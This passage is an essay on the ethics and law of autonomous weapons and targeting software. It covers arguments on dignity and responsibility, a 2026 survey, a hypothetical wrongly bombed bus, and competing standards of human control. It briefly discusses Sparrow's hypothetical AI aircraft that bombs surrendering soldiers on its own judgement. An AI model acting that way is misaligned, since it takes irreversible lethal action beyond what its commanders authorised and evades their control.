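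The reply is weaker when applied to the fighters the machine is meant to kill. A more accurate weapon lowers the danger to bystanders but may raise it for the fighters, so they have no obvious reason to prefer it. The reply is also limited as an answer to the dignity argument, since some philosophers think people can't waive their dignity, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery.

### Killing for the right reasons

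Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give the third argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). It concerns the motives behind a killing more than its effect on the victim. Just war theory has traditionally required a right intention as well as a just cause, and they extend that thought to the individual act:

1. A killing in war should be done for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack, as well as being directed at the right person.
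2. Only something with a mind can act for reasons.
3. An autonomous weapon has no mind, or none of the right kind.
4. So when such a weapon decides to kill, it does not kill for the right reasons, even if a good soldier would have done exactly the same.

The argument for the first premise uses two imagined soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill members of a group he hates. The other is a sociopath who is indifferent to the harm he does. Both obey every rule and kill only lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending them, and would prefer someone who killed reluctantly and because it was necessary. The machine resembles the sociopath because it also gives no weight to the fact that somebody will die.

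This unease is a reason not to use the weapon, but other reasons can outweigh it. If the sociopath were the only soldier who could stop a massacre, a commander should send him. The same goes for a machine that would save many civilians. This argument is therefore the easiest of the three to reconcile with Arkin's hopes, and the weakest basis for a complete ban.

The argument also faces an obvious reply: the person who deploys the machine supplies the reasons. Bullets have no reasons either. If an officer launches an autonomous weapon to stop the guns that are shelling a town, the officer has acted for a good reason, and it seems strange to require that the weapon have reasons too. A defender can point out that the racist's commander may also have had excellent reasons for sending him, and they didn't remove the unease. But the machine is more like the bullet than the racist, because it has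 no bad reasons of its own.

The sociopath is the harder case, and it depends on how much the commander left for him to decide. When an officer sends a weapon against six particular guns for the next half hour, her reasons cover everything it may attack. They cover much less if she sends it to patrol a district for a week and attack anyone who behaves like a fighter. She had a reason to want fighters killed, but none of her reasons concerned the particular man the weapon attacks, or when and where it attacks him. Ukraine's "middle strike" drones, which search a grid square for types of equipment, lie between these cases. The reply defeats the argument when the mission is narrow and gets weaker as the mission widens, as the artillery reply did.

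### Missiles, tanks and people

All three arguments are about killing people, so they don't apply to a weapon that destroys only other weapons. Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because a human operator would be too slow. Shooting down a missile wrongs no one. Asaro suggests that a treaty might exempt missile defences, and Sparrow leaves the Phalanx outside his definition of an autonomous weapon because there is little uncertainty about what it will attack. The same reasoning applies to machines that hunt drones with nobody on board.

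Vehicles are more difficult because most of them have people inside. Sparrow thinks machines could identify tanks, warships and aircraft quite reliably in a limited area, and even more so under the sea, where there are few civilians. That answers an objection about errors but not one about dignity or respect, since a tank's crew are as human as infantry, and an aircraft approaching a ship with a Phalanx may have a pilot. But soldiers have long attacked tanks with little thought for who was in them, and few people consider this a special wrong. Anyone who accepts it will find it hard to object when a machine does the same on a narrow mission.

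The arguments are therefore strongest against weapons that select individual people by how they look or behave. But even a weapon that targets only objects can kill people nearby, as the Russian drone did in Zaporizhzhia.

### The Martens clause

A moral objection doesn't make a weapon unlawful, but one provision of the law of war refers to morality directly. Where no treaty has a rule, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". The Russian diplomat and lawyer Fyodor Martens proposed the provision at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and states have repeated it in later treaties, including the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

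Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. On a narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies, so a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it. On a broad reading, a weapon that offends against humanity or public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons prefer the broad reading, but a 1996 precedent from the International Court of Justice is discouraging for them. The court praised the clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, yet declined to hold that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

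The clause is probably more useful as a reason for states to negotiate a treaty, which is all Sparrow needs. He admits that his argument from custom is weaker than critics of these weapons would like, but he thinks it can justify working for a ban, as moral argument did with chemical weapons. Both he and the campaigners therefore depend on a claim about what the public thinks.

### What people in nine countries think

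The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*, a preprint by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026). The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries for the study between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the machine did progressively more without a person. Respondents also gave their general views, including on whether machines should ever decide over life and death without human control. The table gives average answers to four of the questions.

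| Country | AI analyses satellite images to find supply routes | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
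| US | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the UK. (The preprint mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone but gave lukewarm approval to a machine that does. The wording may explain some of this, since the question described a defence system attacking "enemy units", which might suggest tanks more than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

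They also estimated which attitudes go with support for the six uses taken together. Someone who rated the benefits of AI in general one point higher was on average 0.45 points more supportive, and someone one point more hawkish was 0.17 points more supportive. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support (−0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.01). It was more strongly related to support for the fully autonomous system alone, which people one standard deviation higher in principled opposition rated 0.17 points lower. People one standard deviation higher in perceived benefits rated that system 0.74 points higher. The team had not planned this last analysis before collecting the data, and all of these results are correlations that don't establish causes.

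The averages may also overstate public acceptance. About a third of the French respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system, compared with a tenth of the Chinese. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated.

How much public opinion bears on the moral question depends on the argument. If killing by machine is wrong because it violates a person's dignity, or because it is done without the right reasons, it is wrong whether or not the public approves. A widespread intuition that it is wrong is still some evidence that it is. But the survey didn't ask people to imagine a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so their unease could be about mistakes. A better survey would tell some respondents that the machine kills half as many civilians as soldiers do, and measure how much opposition remained.

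Public opinion matters more directly to Sparrow's second argument, because one of its premises is about what people think. The survey gives that premise mixed support. Respondents in eight of the nine countries leaned clearly towards calling lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, with averages between 5.15 and 5.73, and the Chinese average was 4.98. Yet many respondents tolerated the particular system described. It is also unclear whose opinion should count. If the wrong lies in what an attack expresses to the enemy, the opinions of the people attacked seem at least as important as those of the public at home, and the survey didn't cover Ukraine or Russia.

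Customs also change. If soldiers and civilians grew used to these weapons over twenty years of war, the third premise of Sparrow's argument would become false and the argument would no longer apply. People who believe that such killing is wrong in itself usually mean that it would still be wrong if people got used to it. To defend that view they need the dignity argument, and artillery raises difficulties for that argument.

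## Who is responsible when a machine-guided attack goes wrong?

A common objection to killing by machine is that there may be nobody to blame afterwards. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the manual, which explains what the machine will do. Similarly, a user who burns her house down with a candle is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

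A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its maker can't predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this, and a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that society has to face a responsibility gap.

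His lift learns while it is in use. An army can instead train a classifier, test it and then leave it unchanged, which gives the makers a much better chance of finding out how it behaves before anyone relies on it. They may still miss a fault that the tests don't reveal.

### Programmer, commander or machine?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

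The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway accepts the risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

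Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. When shells land off target, the officer who ordered the fire is held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow accepts this rule for existing weapons but thinks it becomes unfair as weapons grow more autonomous. If the machine really chooses its own targets, convicting the officer would punish her for a choice she didn't control.

Holding the machine itself responsible would require a way to punish it, and punishment involves suffering. An army could dismantle it, but the victims' families would hardly see that as justice. A machine that could suffer would count morally as a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

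Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to answer for them. He holds that the least we owe the people we kill is that somebody answers for the decision, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he thinks it is unjust to use a weapon that typically does so. An army could insist on blaming the commander anyway, but that would be unjust to her instead of to the victims.

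Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine with enough of a mind to make the choice instead of the commander, but not enough to be held responsible for it. The drones and targeting software in use today are much simpler. But Sparrow adds that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies on information from a machine. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks another aircraft as hostile. This version is much closer to how armies now work.

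### The bus

Suppose that in 2022 a company trains a model on drone footage of a border region. The enemy's troop carriers in that footage are long, boxy and dark green, and nearly all the civilian buses are white. The model learns to tell the two apart very well. In 2025 a local bus firm buys thirty dark green second-hand coaches. The following year a drone films one of them at dusk, on a road that enemy reinforcements also use, and the software labels it a troop carrier with a score of 0.93. An analyst looks at the image for 20 seconds and approves the label. The commander orders a strike, which kills 31 passengers.

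| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | What each frame from 2022 showed, but not where the army would use the model | Very little, since her labels were correct |
| Developer | The footage was from 2022 and included almost no dark buses | Collected newer footage, or built in a warning that the training data was old |
| Tester | The model scored 97% on other footage from 2022. She asked for recent footage, but her manager refused because of a deadline | Withheld approval, or put the limitation on the first page of her report instead of page 40 |
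| Analyst | The label, the score and a blurred image, but not the age of the training data | Replayed the last hour of video, in which the coach stopped at three bus stops |
| Commander | An analyst had confirmed a troop carrier on a road the enemy used | Asked what the analyst had checked, or waited for a second drone |
| State | Its procurement office had the test report, and another unit had reported a near miss with a green coach nine days earlier | Required a new test before this deployment, and warned every unit |

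Responsibility is hard to assign in this story, even though no machine has a will of its own, because no one person had all the knowledge needed to prevent the deaths. The developer knew that the footage was old but not where the army would use the model, and the commander who used it did not know that the footage was old. Kate Devitt, who studies military AI at the University of Queensland, cites a 1996 paper in which Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" among four ways computers obscure accountability.

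Still, several of these people did something wrong. The tester's manager risked other people's lives to meet a deadline, the procurement office failed to pass on a warning, and the analyst could have replayed the video. None of these failures seems bad enough to account for 31 deaths, but blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. If two drivers race each other through a town and one hits a pedestrian, both may be seriously to blame.

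Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the commander had read the tester's warning and the report of the near miss, it would have been reckless to order the strike without a further check. If the coaches had arrived that same morning, no reasonable test could have included them, and perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong.

### Tolerable failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is at least negligent, and Simpson and Müller think the same of anyone who gives one to a nearly autonomous machine.

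They do accept that a smaller gap exists, and they use the example of a bridge to explain it. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. This required reliability is its tolerance level, and whoever sets it must weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the harm a collapse would do. An engineer or inspector is probably to blame if the bridge falls under conditions it should have withstood, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years.

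A weapon would have a tolerance level too, such as one civilian attacked for every 100 fighters. Regulators would be to blame if they failed to set one, engineers if they built a weapon that didn't meet it, and commanders if they used the weapon outside its permitted conditions. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did what morality requires, and nobody would deserve blame for those deaths. Somebody might owe compensation, though, as a drug company may for the rare side effects of a drug it is right to sell.

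It isn't obvious why civilians on the other side should accept this. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face some risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
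| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted, which is hard to justify to them. G helps some people more than others but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think that a good enough weapon is like G, because the soldiers it replaces no longer face any risk and enemy civilians face less than before. They therefore require the weapon to endanger civilians less than human soldiers would, and as little as the technology allows.

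One wrongly bombed coach can't show whether the software meets a limit of one in 100, just as one patient's hallucinations can't show that a drug is unsafe. That requires counting the errors over many uses, and armed forces don't publish such counts. An average can also hide who bears the risk. If the software mistakes green coaches for troop carriers, it might make most civilians safer while putting the people who ride those coaches in much greater danger, which for them would be like policy F.

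### Command, software and the blank check

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Even without steering a weapon, a commander has some control over the harm it does because she can limit where and when it operates or decline to launch it. On this view, Sparrow's officer bears some responsibility. The argument is less helpful in the bus case, where the commander could easily have stopped the strike but lacked knowledge. Her responsibility depends on whether she should have asked more before giving the order.

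Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command, but he divides responsibility among the people in it. This suits a case with six participants better than searching for one culprit, though someone still has to decide how much each participant should have known.

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon. It argues that the machine makes no real decisions and that its behaviour comes from decisions people made when they built and programmed it. This fits the bus case fairly well, since people chose the footage, the test and the deadline. But the model learned in training to treat green coaches as troop carriers, which nobody had chosen, and the people behind the software are to blame for that pattern only if they should have found it.

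Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, concede most of Sparrow's argument but propose that before an army uses autonomous weapons, someone of very high rank, such as a president or a general, must sign a "blank check", publicly accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' misconduct as part of her job, even when nothing she did caused it. If nobody will sign, they argue, the army should not use the weapons.

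The scheme would give the signatory a strong reason to read page 40 of the test report. But agreeing to a punishment doesn't make anyone guilty. A court that accepted a father's offer to go to prison for his son's crime would be punishing the wrong man. Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility need not rest on having caused the act. Someone who knew about the green coaches and signed anyway would be to blame on any theory, whether or not she had agreed to be punished. Someone who couldn't have known would be volunteering to be punished for something that wasn't her fault. The families would at least have a person to face, which is part of what Sparrow wanted, provided that the state was willing to punish its own president.

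### Blame, crime, command and the state

"Responsible" can mean several things here, and they require different states of mind.

| Form of responsibility | What it requires | State of mind | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A faulty act that contributed to the harm | Intention, recklessness or negligence | Probably the tester's manager and the procurement office, perhaps the analyst |
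| Criminal guilt for attacking civilians | A deliberate attack on civilians | Intent and knowledge at the International Criminal Court, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness | Probably nobody |
| Command responsibility | A crime by forces under the commander's effective control, which she failed to prevent or punish | She knew, or had reason to know, of the crime | Nobody, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
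| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces or officials | None in general, though the particular rule may require one | The state, if it neglected feasible precautions |

A reckless person foresees a harm and goes ahead, while a negligent person fails to consider a harm that was probable. Devitt adds that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. Ignorance excuses them unless it was their own fault.

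Criminal guilt is much harder to establish. The analyst and the commander honestly believed that the coach carried troops, and under the International Criminal Court's statute a mistaken belief, even a careless one, can rule out the required intent. National military law may go further. An American officer can face a court martial for dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence.

In law, "command responsibility" applies only to commanders who let their forces commit crimes or leave those crimes unpunished. A classifier can't commit a crime, and the analyst didn't commit one if he made an honest mistake. The commander could still be guilty of a crime of her own, for example if she knew the vehicle was a bus.

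State responsibility comes closest to filling the gap, because nobody has to identify a guilty soldier first. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions it may owe compensation for violations. The ignored near miss would be good evidence that this state had neglected its duty to take precautions. In practice, few victims can bring a claim against a foreign state. Compensation also wouldn't meet Sparrow's requirement that a person answer for each death.

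Criminal law has a gap that predates targeting software, since a pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is not usually a war criminal. The software may widen this gap by giving everyone involved an honest reason to believe that somebody else has checked the target.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

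Devitt illustrates this with a civilian case. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, changed the label to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alarm with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had turned down the car's safety settings because they produced too many alerts, and a year earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

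She was at fault, since she could have taken control of the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Attention drifts during long monitoring tasks, as researchers have known since the Second World War, when naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples". Unlike the "bad apples" who commit crimes, they are decent people whose working conditions leave them little chance to act well.

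Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The punishments included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the human and technical systems behind the attack. The case is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because those punished included a general as well as the aircrew.

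In the bus case, the analyst is the person most likely to end up in the crumple zone. The system's log would show his name and the 20 seconds he spent on the image, but not the conversation in which a manager refused the tester recent footage. Lukas Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on command responsibility in the broad moral sense. A log makes a decision traceable by letting investigators reconstruct how the system reached its output, while accountability means that a particular person has to answer for the result.

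Filler thinks that any responsibility gap comes from the choices of institutions, not from the technology. He argues that responsibility follows authority. Developers answer for the design limits they could have foreseen, operators for their judgement of the situation, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. He discusses a case much like the bus, in which a model trained in cities flags normal behaviour in the countryside as hostile. In his view the machine hasn't failed, and the fault lies with the person who trusted its certification without considering the context. He thinks a commander who can't explain when and where a system is reliable should not delegate lethal action to it.

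This moves blame from the analyst to the commander, but it may put too much on her. She can meet Filler's standard only if the test report reaches her in a form she can use and the supplier hasn't kept the training data secret. Otherwise she may end up in the crumple zone herself. Filler also cites the navy captain who loses her command over a collision that happened while she was asleep. Losing command is a reasonable condition of holding the post, but it doesn't follow that the captain should go to prison.

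Devitt proposes looking for crumple zones before an army deploys a system. Researchers would go through an operator's decisions one by one and ask when he felt responsible, free to apply his own judgement and capable of deciding. An analyst might answer that he felt responsible for every label he confirmed but had no time to replay the video. The army could then give him more time, or stop treating his approval as a check.

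## What counts as human judgement over force?

In the bus case, a person looked at a blurred image for 20 seconds before approving the attack, and his review did nothing to protect the passengers. Putting a human in the loop is therefore a weak safeguard on its own, and most people who want rules for military AI ask for more. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers concrete limits on how armies use autonomous weapons. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The same attack can meet one of these standards and fail another.

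### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In 2013 it proposed that the people responsible for an attack should have adequate information about the target area and about why a system had suggested a particular target. It also proposed that a person should have to take some positive step to start the attack, and that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack should be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 left the details to governments. The word "meaningful" was vague enough for states with very different views to start talking. Critics object to that vagueness because any government can say it supports meaningful control.

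The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls what she does if the process behind her action would respond to good reasons for acting differently, and if she has accepted that process as her own. A driver who would brake for a child controls her car in this sense even on a day when no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to combinations of people and machines, and set two conditions:

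- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: for whatever the system does, there must be at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who recognises that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

One way to test for tracking is to change a single fact. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a missile launcher but would hold back if an ambulance stopped beside it. If the ambulance arrives and the weapon attacks anyway, it isn't tracking her reasons, even if it reliably hits launchers.

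On this theory, having a person in the loop is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for control. An analyst who would approve anything on his screen doesn't make the system any more responsive to reasons, while a machine that reliably held its fire when ambulances appeared would respond to the relevant reason by itself. The theory is therefore more permissive of autonomous weapons than many of the campaigners who use the same phrase. It also wouldn't satisfy Asaro, who wants a person to consider every use of force even if a machine would reach the same answer.

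One difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. If an army is willing to kill thirty civilians for a minor target, software that applies this policy tracks the commanders' reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they mean moral reasons, and that this policy is immoral. But then we have to know which attacks are justified before we can tell whether a system is under control, and that requires resolving the dispute over proportionality. Tracing is easier to check, since an investigator can ask each person what she understood. Probably nobody in the bus case would pass, because no one person knew enough about the system.

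### The limits proposed by the Red Cross

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would ban two kinds of weapon completely: those whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would allow others subject to limits on:

- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks
- duration, area and number of attacks, so that a person can still make a judgement about the specific attack
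- situations, for example only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The dignity argument had difficulty establishing how much time and ground one human decision can cover. The ICRC's limits are a practical answer, because a commander can hardly have considered an attack that happens days later and far away. The limits are also easier to check than how carefully an officer thought, because a lawyer can look up a weapon's permitted flight time in its mission file.

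The ICRC doesn't give numerical limits, and there may be no good general ones. A weapon that could operate harmlessly for two hours over an empty sea could be far too dangerous to use for two minutes over a market. Someone who agrees with Arkin could object that the ban on targeting people would rule out a machine even if tests showed that it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The ICRC bases the ban partly on ethics and partly on the difficulty of protecting civilians and fighters who have surrendered or been wounded. Better software could reduce that difficulty, but it wouldn't resolve the ethical objection to such weapons.

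### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to build each weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and most of it is about procedure.

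Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators need training and a display they can understand. For most weapons that choose their own targets, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the environment requires new approval, which is a sensible response to distribution shift.

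This senior review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems such as the Phalanx that defend ships and bases and attack only objects, or non-lethal weapons used against objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Pentagon officials sometimes give the impression, however, that a human is required. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That might be true if "in the loop" includes the officer who launches the weapon, but almost every weapon has someone who launches it, so the phrase would then rule out very little.

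Defenders of the American standard think its flexibility is a strength. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that officials wrote it to be adaptable to new technologies. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The Phalanx makes this plausible, because requiring an operator to approve each shot at an incoming missile would put the sailors on board in more danger without making civilians any safer.

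The 2018 paper also distinguishes judgement from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if he approves its recommended strikes by reflex. Conversely, a planner may think for a day about where to send a missile that nobody can recall after launch.

These are good reasons not to impose one rule on every weapon, but weaker reasons for leaving "appropriate" undefined, because the Pentagon could set different limits for a ship's gun and a drone that hunts vehicles. Perhaps the senior reviewers already do this, but the department doesn't generally publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell. The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This resembles Simpson and Müller's tolerance level for a bridge, except that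 there is no published figure for the acceptable level.

### A munition and 80 approvals

Suppose an officer expects the enemy to move air-defence launchers into an area of farmland. She releases a munition to search 10 square kilometres for two hours and dive onto any launcher of one model. The munition has no radio link after release. She has studied footage from an hour earlier, which shows two farmhouses and a road.

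A square of that size is a little over 3 kilometres across, so a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses it in about four minutes. Her information about the farmhouses will probably stay accurate for two hours, but her information about the traffic is already out of date.

The munition responds to one of the officer's reasons, the presence of a launcher. It doesn't respond to a school bus stopping behind the launcher or the crew coming out with their hands up, so it fails the tracking condition. It might meet that condition over empty desert, where those reasons would rarely come up. It can meet the tracing condition if the officer knows its limits and accepts that she will have to answer for what it hits.

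Under the ICRC's limits, the target is acceptable because a launcher is military by nature. The mission still breaches the limits because there are civilian homes in the area and nobody can call the munition off. The passing traffic suggests that two hours and 10 square kilometres are too much, though this is hard to judge without numbers.

Under the American directive, the munition's classification depends on whether the officer has selected a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. A model of launcher does not count as such a group, so the munition is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval before development and again before entering service. Once it has those approvals, the directive allows the mission, because the officer chose the time and area herself and a radio link isn't required. She must still obey the law of war, which could forbid the attack if she expects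 too much harm to civilians.

Now suppose another officer works at a headquarters where software recommends 80 buildings and vehicles as targets in an hour. He must approve or reject each one, so he has an average of 45 seconds per target. His screen shows an image, a label, a confidence score and an estimate of civilian harm. If a proper check of the latest footage and other records takes five minutes, checking all 80 would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the army would need seven officers to keep up.

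The average understates the time he has for difficult targets, because some targets are easy. If 60 of them are tanks alone in fields and take ten seconds each, he has two and a half minutes for each of the other 20, which is still only half the time they need.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the officer and the software as one system. That system tracks the relevant reasons only if the officer would notice a reason to hold fire and act on it, which experiments on reviewers' behaviour can partly test. It fails to track them if the reason never appears on his screen, for example because a barracks became a clinic after the database was last updated. It is also doubtful that the system meets the tracing condition, because the officer can hardly understand what the system might do if nobody has told him how old its data are.

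The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons don't apply to him, because he selects every target himself. He still has the ordinary legal duty to take feasible steps to verify each one. The directive doesn't apply to the software either, because it covers only weapon systems. Pentagon officials could truthfully describe him as a human in the loop, even though his approvals might show very little judgement in the 2018 paper's sense.

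| Standard | Munition searching 10 square kilometres for two hours | Officer approving 80 targets in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking where civilians may appear, but can pass tracing | Fails tracking if he would approve whatever appears, and probably fails tracing |
| ICRC | Fails on situation and supervision | Outside the proposed limits |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior approval | Outside the directive |

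The ICRC and the Pentagon disagree about the munition, and much of the public debate is about weapons like it. Only the standard of meaningful human control can be used to judge the officer's case. Yet the officer could approve 160 attacks in the same two hours in which the munition can explode only once.

The army could satisfy all three standards by giving the munition a radio link and an operator who can call it off, sending it over empty desert, and shortening the search. The officer mostly needs more colleagues or fewer targets. A better display would help only if he had time to read it.

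### Is targeting software a weapon?

A 2026 proposal from the think tank CSIS would address this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system.

The current boundary of Directive 3000.09 is hard to defend. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank the ones selected. It may not cover the same program doing this on a computer at headquarters, although in either case a person may die because of how the program labelled him.

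If officials had applied the directive's existing rules to such software, the army in the bus case would have needed realistic tests, trained operators and a legal review. It would also have had to watch for changes in the surroundings that could make the software fail, and might then have noticed the thirty green coaches. The software probably wouldn't have needed the senior review, since an operator still chose each target. The rules also wouldn't have required the army to give the officer with 80 recommendations more than 45 seconds for each.

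One objection is that it's hard to decide which tools should need a weapons review, since maps, weather forecasts and satellite images all affect targeting. If every new map needed one, units would keep using old maps, which could kill people too. It might be reasonable to require reviews only for software that labels something as a target or ranks it for attack. French makes a similar distinction between a device that reports what men are doing and one that labels them hostile.

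According to NOTUS, the US Senate's version of this year's defence bill would require the military to incorporate "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it plans attacks with AI. This would extend the American standard for weapons to planning software. But the bill doesn't define that judgement, so the Pentagon could claim that 45 seconds is appropriate. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in the summer of 2026.

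### Has the Pentagon changed its directive?

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review every year after that.

As of late November, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or issued the revision without announcing it, so nobody outside the department can say with confidence what the current text requires. The latest public version is from 2023.

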